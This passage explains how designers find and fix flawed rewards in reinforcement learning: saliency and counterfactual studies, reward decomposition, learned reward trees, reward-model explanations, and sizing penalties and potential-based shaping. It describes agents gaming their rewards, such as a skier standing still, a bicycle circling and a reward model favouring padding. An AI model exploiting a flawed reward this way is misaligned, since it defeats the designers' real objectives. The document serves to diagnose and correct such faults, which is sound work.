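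Changing the reward would also have worked in Pong. In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, because beginners rarely score points, which slows learning. Agents trained with this extra reward didn't rely on the enemy either. A designer who tried this first might have concluded that the original reward was wrong, so if changing the reward fixes a behaviour, that is weak evidence about what caused it.

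Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had also come to suspect a Pong agent several years earlier. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), they blurred small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much each blur changed the policy's output. Their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time while paying little attention to anything but its own paddle, at least until it had played its winning shot. They took this as evidence that it had overfitted to that opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46 claims of this kind from 11 papers and recorded that no experiment had tested this one. Such a claim needs an experiment like altering the opponent, which Delfosse and colleagues later did with their own agents.

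### Kangaroo and Skiing

Delfosse and colleagues blamed the reward in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. They say agents stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because this earns more total reward than climbing. They added a reward for progress towards the joey, given for moving in the right direction along each floor and for moving up. With it, the agents completed the level every time.

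The agents' scores make this diagnosis less certain. The agents that climbed averaged 4,050 points, and the SCoBots without the extra reward averaged 2,777. Climbing earned more than the behaviour those SCoBots had learned, which suggests that poor exploration was at least part of the problem. The climbing agents also had simpler inputs and fewer actions to choose from, which may have helped them. However, an ordinary deep network scored 13,297 in an older version of the game. If it did so by punching, the reward does favour punching over the rescue, but only for an agent skilled enough to exploit it.

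Skiing is a clearer example of good behaviour that scores higher but that agents fail to learn. The skier loses a few points at every step as a time penalty, and the large reward for passing between pairs of flags comes only at the end of the run. SCoBots without extra rewards averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098, while a human scores −4,336. The agents couldn't connect the reward at the end with flags they had passed long before.

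Delfosse and colleagues dealt with this by adding a reward based on the skier's position relative to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them. The fault was in the new reward, which kept rewarding the skier for standing still in the right place. They then added a reward for speed, and the average rose to −6,530.

### Whether explanations help people find the flaw

All of this assumes that a reviewer notices the odd behaviour. Researchers have tested that assumption with several kinds of explanation, though mostly not with surrogate trees.

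*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested video summaries of agents playing a version of Pac-Man. The algorithm runs 50 simulated games and keeps five clips around the most important states. A state's importance is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Participants choosing an agent to play on their behalf picked the better player significantly more often after watching these summaries than after watching random clips or the first clips of a game. However, the study defined the better player as the one that scores more, and an agent that exploits a faulty reward also scores well. Because importance depends on the agent's Q-values, the clips would also tend to miss the vehicle's encounter near the obstacle, just as VIPER's weights do.

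The flaw was harder to see in the experiment by Olson and colleagues, who hid the ship's position from a Space Invaders agent. The agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people couldn't pick it out by watching it play. The 60 participants, who were not experts in machine learning, first saw a video of each agent and then a pair of images for each of 20 moments of play. One image showed the actual game, and the other a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For half of the participants, a generative network made the second image by changing the first as little as possible. The other half saw the closest match from 25 million recorded frames.

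| Second image | Identified the flawed agent from the video | Identified it after the images |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Closest recorded frame | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The generated images helped because they never moved the flawed agent's ship. The ship's position didn't affect what the agent did, so the images had no reason to change it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports the same pattern with a second image generator. Of the participants who saw generated images, 60% also worked out that the agent couldn't see its ship, which none of them had worked out from the video. The recorded frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways and confused people, although the drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance.

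This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a flaw that behaviour alone does not. However, the participants had an easier task than a designer does, because they knew that exactly one agent had a faulty sensor and chose the hidden object from a list of four. The faulty agent lacked information, so a correct diagnosis would have led to repairing its inputs.

People may do better when they can search for specific situations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested this with a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, a tool that retrieves clips matching conditions the user selects, such as a lane and a position relative to other cars. The other five watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

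Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS. Four of those five had included the right trigger among their early guesses, but three gave it up for a vaguer answer because they couldn't call up the clips they needed to test it. Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the ASQ-IT users worked much like an engineer who checks a branch by collecting states that fit its conditions.

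Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, came closest to asking people to infer a reward from behaviour. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 participants explanations of single moments and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

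| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Most of the forecast's advantage came from the agent that was trying to die, which participants could recognise by the minus sign because only that agent had negative rewards. Participants who saw the videos identified it only 45% of the time, and often thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. For all four agents, participants who saw the saliency maps chose a wrong goal more often than the right one.

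Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Those who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were right only 21% of the time. The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some said the instructions confused them. Designers know the reward formula and can run a simulator, so they should do better, but they have no more reason than the participants did to trust a diagnosis because it feels obvious.

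## Finding the reward term behind a bad action

Suppose simulator runs confirm that the vehicle gets more reward by keeping its speed near an obstacle than by braking. The designer then knows that the reward function is at fault, but not which term to change. That is easy to guess when there are two terms, but hard when there are ten and their effects add up over hundreds of steps. Reward decomposition helps by learning a separate Q-value for each reward term, which shows how much each one contributes to the agent's preference for an action.

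### Why a Q-value splits by term

The proof starts with the Q-value as an expected sum of rewards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …]

Each reward in this sum is itself a weighted sum of measurements, *w*₁φ₁ + … + *w*ₙφₙ. Writing φ₁(1) for the first measurement at step 1, and grouping by measurement instead of by step, gives

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*w*₁(φ₁(1) + γφ₁(2) + …) + … + *w*ₙ(φₙ(1) + γφₙ(2) + …)]

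The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the quantities depend on one another, and constant weights can move outside. So

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*ᵢ is the discounted total of measurement *i* to expect after the action. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give this proof. Each measurement can be as complicated as the designer likes, but the reward has to add them up. A reward that multiplied progress by safety would not split this way. Every *Q*ᵢ must also assume the same policy after the first action.

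If the vehicle keeps its speed, the expected total of the collision measurement is 0.02, which the weight of −100 turns into −2 points. The designer can check the 0.02 by counting crashes in a simulator, but cannot use a simulator to determine whether −100 is the right weight for a crash.

### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their reward difference explanation subtracts the values of one action from those of the other, term by term:

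| | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Brake | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Difference | +4 | −2 | +2 |

Keeping speed gains 4 points on progress and loses 2 on collisions, so the vehicle keeps its speed because of the progress term.

A reward with many terms produces a long list of differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the most important ones:

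1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage of the chosen action.
2. Take positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds the disadvantage. These are the critical reasons for the action.
3. Subtract the smallest of these reasons from their sum.
4. Take negative differences, largest first, until their combined size exceeds the result of step 3. These are the critical reasons against the action, and they show why every reason from step 2 was necessary.

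In the table, the disadvantage is 2 and progress alone gives 4, so progress is the only critical reason for keeping speed. Collision is the only reason against it.

Now suppose the vehicle had six terms, with these invented differences between keeping speed and braking:

| Term | Difference |
|---|---|
| Progress | +4 |
| Smooth ride | +3 |
| Energy | +0.5 |
| Closeness to obstacles | −3.5 |
| Collision | −2 |
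| Noise | −0.2 |

Progress alone gives 4 points, too few to outweigh the disadvantage of 5.7, but progress and a smooth ride together give 7. Closeness and collision together come to 5.5, which exceeds the 4 points left without the smooth ride. The explanation therefore includes these four terms and leaves out energy and noise. A designer who had suspected only the progress term learns that the penalty for jerky driving also discourages braking.

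A reward term that is sufficient to explain an action may not be necessary for it. Suppose the differences were +3 for progress, +3 for a smooth ride and −2 for collisions. Either positive term alone would outweigh the collisions, so the explanation would include only one of them. Deleting that term would leave the vehicle's choice unchanged, because the other would still outweigh the collisions. A designer should look at the full list of differences before editing the reward function.

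Neither explanation identifies which term is wrong. A missing term doesn't appear in the differences, so they look the same whether the collision penalty is too small or the reward lacks a term for frightening bystanders.

### Learning values that match the policy

An agent learns Q-values by repeatedly adjusting its estimate for an action towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its next action. When there are several sets of Q-values, the choice of that next action matters. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules:

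- HRA (hybrid reward architecture) uses the next action that is best for each term separately.
- drSARSA uses the action the agent actually takes in training, including the random ones it takes to explore.
- drQ uses the action with the highest total over all terms.

HRA's estimates can be badly wrong because they assume that the agent will do several incompatible things. In a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, an agent trained with HRA reached the square below a treasure worth 15 points, then pushed against a wall until the episode ended. The decomposed values showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it would end the episode, while the value of every other action included both the treasure and some gold among the cliffs, which the agent never went to collect.

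Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's policy and separate values both converge to the correct ones if the agent stores a value for every state-action pair in a table and tries each pair often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world, networks trained with drQ and drSARSA learned values very close to the true ones.

They then applied the method to Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task. Its reward includes 100 points for a safe landing, a penalty of 100 for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and shaping terms that reward the agent for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and staying upright. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the speed and distance terms. The landing and crash terms had hardly any effect there, although one might expect the crash penalty to matter most near the pad. The pattern was similar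 at other decisions.

This is a useful warning for a designer who cares about safe landings, because it shows that other reward terms are influencing the craft's actions. The reward function may still be sound, since some kinds of shaping speed up learning without changing which policy is best. To find out, the designer would have to look for cases where the shaping terms favor actions that make a safe landing less likely.

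### What people learn from reward bars

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested their tools themselves. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) instead tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. The agent's reward had six terms, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

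At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a bar for each reward term's predicted value, a third saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (*p* = 0.005). Pooled together, the people who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than everyone who didn't (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

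The most relevant finding for debugging is that the agent's values overstated the penalties for damaging friendly forts. They predicted heavy penalties even when the agent was attacking enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. The error came from drSARSA, which learned values that included the random attacks the agent made while exploring, even though those attacks stopped once training was over. Eight participants noticed that the predicted penalties were exaggerated. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of the participants who had.

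The bars were less help in predicting the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve with practice. At one decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Having both also slowed people down by more than the separate delays from bars and maps combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the journal version of the study, describes the mental load of the combined explanation as disproportionately high.

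Participants had to understand an agent that played well. They didn't have to find a faulty reward term, so the study only indirectly supports using explanations for that purpose.

### SAC-D and the influence of a term

A vehicle that can set any speed has too many possible actions to compare one by one. Such agents often learn with an actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) estimates Q-values and another (the actor, which is the policy) shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular version that adds a small bonus for varied actions, so that the agent doesn't settle on one too early.

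MacGlashan and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, adapted SAC to decomposed rewards and called the result SAC-D. It works as follows:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward term and one for the variety bonus.
2. Train each output on its own term, with the current policy choosing the next action for all of them.
3. Multiply the outputs by their weights, add them up, and shift the policy towards actions with a higher total.

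SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to be too optimistic. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward term makes the total too pessimistic, and this version performed clearly worse than SAC. SAC-D instead uses all the estimates from whichever critic has the lower total. The researchers also added CAGrad, which stops large errors in one term from disrupting what the network learns about the others.

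With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall on eight simulated control tasks, but it trained much more slowly. On a walking task, it ran at 26 steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC. Without CAGrad, it ran at 142 steps per second on that task. It then performed about as well on most tasks, but much worse on a four-legged robot task whose episodes rarely ended early.

To find out how much a term matters to a decision, one could remove it, retrain the agent and measure how far its action moves. That would be expensive to repeat for every term, so MacGlashan and colleagues approximate it with a single small training step:

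influence of term *i* = λ‖∇*Q*(*s*, *a*) − ∇*Q*₋ᵢ(*s*, *a*)‖

Here *a* is the policy's action, *Q*₋ᵢ is the total value without term *i*, λ is the step size, ∇ is the slope of the value as the action changes, and the double bars give the length of the result. Since *Q* and *Q*₋ᵢ differ only by *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ, the formula simplifies to λ‖*w*ᵢ∇*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)‖, which measures how steeply the term's weighted value changes around the chosen action. Dividing this by the sum over all terms gives the term's share, or fractional influence.

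A term can therefore have a large value and no influence. Suppose the vehicle also receives a bonus of 50 for reaching its destination, which it almost always does at any reasonable speed (the numbers are again invented):

| Term | Value at current speed | Change per extra m/s | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival bonus | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Progress | 10 | +0.8 | 62% |
| Collision | −2 | −0.5 | 38% |

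The bonus accounts for most of the vehicle's expected reward, but the vehicle gets it at any speed. The progress and collision terms determine the speed. Their slopes add up to +0.3, so the next training step makes the vehicle faster.

Influence has no sign, so a designer has to check separately whether a term pushes the agent towards the bad action or away from it. The shares can also be uninformative once training has finished. At a speed where the total value peaks, the slopes add up to zero, so if only progress and collision depend on speed, their slopes are equal and opposite. Each term then gets a share of 50%, however badly the designer chose the weights.

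Influence is more useful for following changes over time. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted it for one run of a two-legged robot on rough ground. The reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points, where the penalty for falling had more: when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and when it reached an obstacle it could not pass and stood there rather than fall. In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large share of the influence throughout training, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues had found with their own method.

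### Three diagnoses

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated their tools on three problems. In Lunar Lander, they compared each term's predicted value with the reward the agent later received. The agent landed well and most predictions were accurate, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat after touchdown when it should have kept rising.

The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The agent's observations stayed the same during this wait, so they didn't indicate whether the reward was one step away or thirty. The researchers added a feature that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving, and trained new predictors with and without it on 2,000 recorded runs. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the feature, the correlation between predicted and actual landing reward rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.00, and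 the typical error fell from 5.6 to 1.1 points. The problem was missing state information, and the reward needed no change.

Another problem was that the agent sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash term, which should never be above zero because a crash can only lose points. This happened once the agent had learned to land and its predictions for the term fluctuated around zero. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training targets for this prediction at zero and penalised any positive output. This didn't affect how well the agent learned, but it made the agent's values easier to interpret.

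Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen a more extreme version with HRA, where terms that could only lose points had huge positive values. They traced this to the algorithm that adjusts the network, which made small positive errors early on and amplified them in later updates. A single combined Q-value would probably have hidden both mistakes, because a total can be positive or negative. An engineer who reads decomposed values should first check that each term has a possible sign, since a wrong sign could make a crash look like a reason to take an action.

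In the remaining case, the two-legged robot stood still early in training. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it receives the penalty for falling long before it receives the reward for moving forward. The decomposed values were consistent with this explanation. Early on, the failure term had much more influence than the forward term, and the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero.

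The researchers started training with the weight on the failure term at 0.01 and gradually raised it to its normal value of 1. Because the weights are not part of the separate Q-values, this did not change what each output of the critic had to predict. Over ten trials, the robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than robots trained with a constant weight.

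The robot ended with its original reward function, so the reward itself was not wrong. Standing still was a temporary failure to explore, and SAC-D eventually learned to walk without the schedule. None of the three cases involved a reward that ranked bad behaviour above good. The cases are good evidence that decomposed values help engineers find out why an agent learns badly, but weaker evidence that engineers can use them to locate a misspecified term. The researchers also chose familiar tasks on which they could already get good results, and did not compare their approach with other ways of finding the same faults.

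### Why the values do not predict a retrained agent

A designer can use the decomposed values to try out new weights without any training. For the vehicle, the designer could multiply the collision values by three and check whether braking now has the highest total value. The result is correct only for a vehicle that drives on afterwards under its present policy, because every value assumes this. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that designers cannot use the values to predict what will happen once the agent has retrained under the new weights.

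A vehicle trained with a larger collision penalty may learn to brake at 5 metres, as the designer hoped. It may also slow down much earlier, choose a different street or stay still, and then it may never reach the state the designer used in the calculation. Scoring the old policy with the new weights gives a correct total, which is the minimum the best new policy can earn, but it does not show how the new policy will earn its reward. The designer therefore cannot choose the size of the penalty from the table alone and has to inspect the retrained policy.

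The values are also only the network's estimates, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. A designer can check them by running both actions in a simulator and adding up the rewards for each term separately.

### Rewards that have no named terms

All of this requires a reward that someone wrote as a sum. In many systems, the reward is instead a neural network that outputs one number, usually learned from people's choices between pairs of examples.

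One way round this is to learn the reward as a tree, in which each leaf gives a fixed reward for states that meet its conditions and so works much like a named term. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) used comparisons by human participants to learn such a tree for a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. The trained car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes ignored it. The tree correctly rewarded being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead and in some states rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right and had driven forward in most of the successful examples, and the tree had learned this coincidence as part of the task.

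Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found faults of this kind before training any policy. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. In the training examples, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The reward tree learned from them had only three tests, which depended mostly on the pole's angle, and no clear limit on the cart's position. As this suggested, agents trained on the tree balanced the pole for all 200 steps when they started in the middle, but scored about 8 when they started near the edge, where agents trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural network trained on the same examples had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could see it only after training agents on the network.

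For the Atari game Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown looked at the game frames that each branch of their reward tree selected. The tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and none when the ship exploded, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Deeper trees were harder to read, and agents trained on the trees' rewards typically scored lower on Beam Rider and Breakout, another Atari game, than agents trained on a neural network's reward.

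A learned reward can also look wrong and still work. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a grid world where an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal square. By altering images of the world, they found that the network predicted a point whenever no goal was visible, even if they had deleted the goal themselves. In a new world with two goals, it predicted about 0 for reaching one of them and slightly less everywhere else. These predictions were wrong, but they still favoured reaching a goal, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward would fail in a world where the agent could destroy the goals.

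Reward models for language models are harder still, because they score whole pieces of text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. This explainer proposes specific habits that the reward model might favour, such as restating the question. To test a proposal, another language model adds the habit to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The explainer then trains on which proposals passed both tests.

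For one reward model, this training raised the share of proposed explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. More than half still failed at least one test, and a rewrite can change more than the habit it targets. The habits the method found in a second reward model included padding, polished wording and an assertive tone.

He and colleagues then added such habits to worse answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to these tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

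## Choosing a penalty that removes the behaviour

Once a designer knows that the reward makes a bad action the best one, they can change the reward so that it no longer does. Engineers often call this reward shaping, but they also use the term for extra rewards with nearly the opposite purpose. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses it for an added signal that can speed up learning while the original reward remains the standard for judging the policy. *Trajectory First* (2025), a paper on training robots, also counts collision penalties as reward shaping, although designers add those to change what the trained robot does. A designer who confuses the two may add a term that cannot remove the behaviour, or may change the objective when they only meant to speed up training.

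### Shaping that keeps the same optimal policies

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the problem to a short chain of places where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Going back and forth forever therefore earns more than reaching the goal.

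Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In Klassen's chain, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step backward, so a loop earns nothing extra. A potential would likewise have rewarded the skier for reaching the flags but not for stopping between them.

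The theorem is that adding *F* to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁))

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second −γΦ(*s*₁). Every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

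γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The policy has no influence on the starting state. The other part, the discounted potential of the last state reached, shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the extra rewards change every policy's return from *s*₀ by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies by return, including which policy is best.

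Suppose the designer of the vehicle assigns a potential of −3 to the state of being fast and within 5 metres of an obstacle, and 0 to every other state. With γ = 1, the vehicle loses 3 points on entering that state and regains them on leaving it. All three actions leave the state, so each gains 3 points. The value of keeping speed rises from 8 to 11, swerving from 7.5 to 10.5 and braking from 6 to 9. The vehicle still keeps its speed, as it would under any other choice of potentials.

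Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change of another form, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can make a policy that is optimal under the new reward suboptimal under the old one. Other changes may be safe in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

The condition on final states is easy to break. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the optimal policy can change if episodes end in states with different potentials. Suppose the designer gives a crashed vehicle a potential of −150 and all other states 0. This adds 150 points to the penalty for a crash, and the vehicle will brake. The designer has changed the objective, even though the formula looks like potential-based shaping.

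Under this condition, shaping cannot teach an agent to avoid a disaster that the original reward does not discourage. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves this for a navigation task with a starting potential of −1. An agent that reaches the goal and an agent that dies on the way both collect exactly 1 point of discounted shaping reward, so their returns differ only in the original reward.

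Potential-based shaping is useful when the reward is right but the agent is slow to learn. It might help with the heavier vehicle that kept its speed even though braking earned more. Ng and colleagues report that good potentials substantially reduced learning time. In one of their grid worlds, the potential was minus the estimated number of steps left to the goal. Müller and Kudenko find that the benefit depends on the Q-values the agent starts with and on the size of the other rewards.

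### How large the penalty has to be

A corrective penalty changes which policy is optimal on purpose. The obvious one for the vehicle is a higher collision cost. Call the cost *c*, which is 100 in the original reward. The three returns are then

keep speed: 10 − 0.02*c*

swerve: 9 − 0.015*c*

brake: 6

Braking beats keeping speed when 0.02*c* is more than 4, and it beats swerving when 0.015*c* is more than 3. Both conditions simplify to *c* > 200. At 200, all three actions earn 6 points.

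Suppose the vehicle's route also includes a narrow passage, which the designer wants it to use. Going through earns 10 points of progress, with a 1.25% chance of collision. A detour earns 8 with no risk. The expected reward for using the passage is 10 − 0.0125*c*, so the vehicle uses it only while the penalty *c* is below 160.

| Collision cost | Keep speed | Swerve | Brake | Passage | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
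| 100 | **8** | 7.5 | 6 | **8.75** | 8 |
| 180 | **6.4** | 6.3 | 6 | 7.75 | **8** |
| 250 | 5 | 5.25 | **6** | 6.9 | **8** |

The designer needs a collision penalty above 200 near the obstacle and below 160 at the passage, so no single value produces the right behaviour in both places. A penalty of 180, for example, is too low for the obstacle and too high for the passage.

This also helps determine whether the vehicle's reward gives collisions too little weight or lacks a term. Braking gives up 200 points of progress for each crash avoided, while the detour gives up only 160. If a designer wants the vehicle to brake near the obstacle but still use the passage, the reward lacks a term, because the designer must either object to something besides the risk of a crash, such as frightening bystanders, or think a crash near the obstacle is worse than one elsewhere.

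So the designer tries a local penalty, which applies only under the conditions of the anomalous branch. The value of keeping speed is 2 points higher than that of braking, so a penalty above 2 makes braking the better of the two. But swerving has a value of 7.5, and it becomes the best action once the penalty exceeds 0.5.

| Local penalty | Keep speed | Swerve | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **8** | 7.5 | 6 |
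| 3 for keeping speed | 5 | **7.5** | 6 |
| 3 for anything except braking | 5 | 4.5 | **6** |

A designer who finds swerving acceptable can stop at the second row. Otherwise they need a second round of correction, or they can use the full list of returns to set the right penalty in one step. Comparing the bad action only with the preferred one is not enough, because the agent will switch to whichever action then has the highest return.

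The penalty must also not deter the vehicle from using the passage. If the passage's walls count as obstacles and the vehicle drives through at more than 8 metres per second, the penalty will apply there too. The passage is worth only 0.75 points more than the detour, so even a penalty of 1 would make the vehicle take the detour. The designer has to add a condition that distinguishes walls from bystanders.

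In practice, the designer has to estimate the 2-point gap from simulator runs. If the estimate is uncertain by half a point, a penalty of 2.1 could easily be too small, while one of 3 leaves a reasonable margin. The collision penalty also has to be larger when the crash comes later, because of discounting. If γ is 0.95, the progress arrives at once and the crash comes ten steps after the decision, the crash counts for only about 60% of its nominal penalty, so the collision penalty needed to make braking the best action rises from 200 to about 334. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) allows for this delay when it derives how large a penalty must be to rank every unsafe action below the safe ones.

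Several researchers have looked for a penalty that a designer could use without knowing the other returns. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

(*R*min − *R*max) × *D* / *C*

Here *R*min and *R*max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task, and *D* is the largest expected length of an episode, in steps. *C* measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference between any two policies in their chance of ending safely, measured from the state where they differ most. If *R*min is lower than the result, the formula uses *R*min instead. If the reward for reaching an unsafe state is below this value, every optimal policy minimises the chance of reaching one.

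For the vehicle without its collision term, the rewards run from 6 to 10, an episode lasts one step, and the closest two policies differ by 0.5 percentage points in their chance of a crash. The formula gives (6 − 10) × 1 / 0.005 = −800. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the formula's result as the smallest penalty that works, but a collision penalty of just over 200 already makes the vehicle brake. The result is better read as a worst-case figure, safe to use when nobody knows the task's rewards in detail. The agent can't easily calculate *C* and *D* in a large task, so their algorithm instead uses the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far.

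*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough penalty yields policies that are both safe and optimal. This helps when the agent can avoid failure altogether, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty. It doesn't help with the narrow passage, where every trip carries some risk and a very large penalty just stops the agent from going through.

### Side effects

A penalty makes every behaviour that avoids it more attractive, including behaviours the designer never considered. Refusing the passage is a mild example. *Trajectory First* reports a more serious one from a task in which a robot has to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the collision penalties, robots trained with an existing method stopped touching the button, and their returns fell to nearly zero. The researchers' own method starts training from movements that already earn a high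 reward, and its robots still pressed the button under the same penalties. Pressing was therefore still worth the risk, and the other robots probably failed to discover this because their early contacts were penalised so heavily.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured how the size of a penalty affected learning speed in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava and sometimes slipped in a random direction. They varied the penalty for lava between 0 and 5 points. Agents trained with small penalties fell in more often, and large penalties slowed learning. One remedy is to raise the penalty gradually, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the two-legged robot that stood still.

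Penalties with a sharp boundary can encourage the unwanted behaviour just outside it. If the vehicle's penalty applies within 5 metres, the vehicle may learn to pass obstacles at full speed at a distance of 5.1 metres. If the chance of a crash there is 1.9%, this earns 8.1 points and no penalty but is hardly safer than before. The designer could instead make the penalty grow smoothly as the distance shrinks. They also have to decide whether to apply it once per encounter or at every step. With a per-step penalty, passing twice as fast halves the total penalty, because the vehicle spends half as many steps near the obstacle.

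*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows how many terms such a reward can need. A robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars, and its reward includes penalties for being near a pillar, colliding with one and going over the top of one, plus a small penalty for every step to discourage long detours. The nearness penalty comes from an artificial potential field. Because the reward subtracts the field's value at each step instead of the change in it, the penalty is not potential-based shaping and can change which path is best, as the designers intended.

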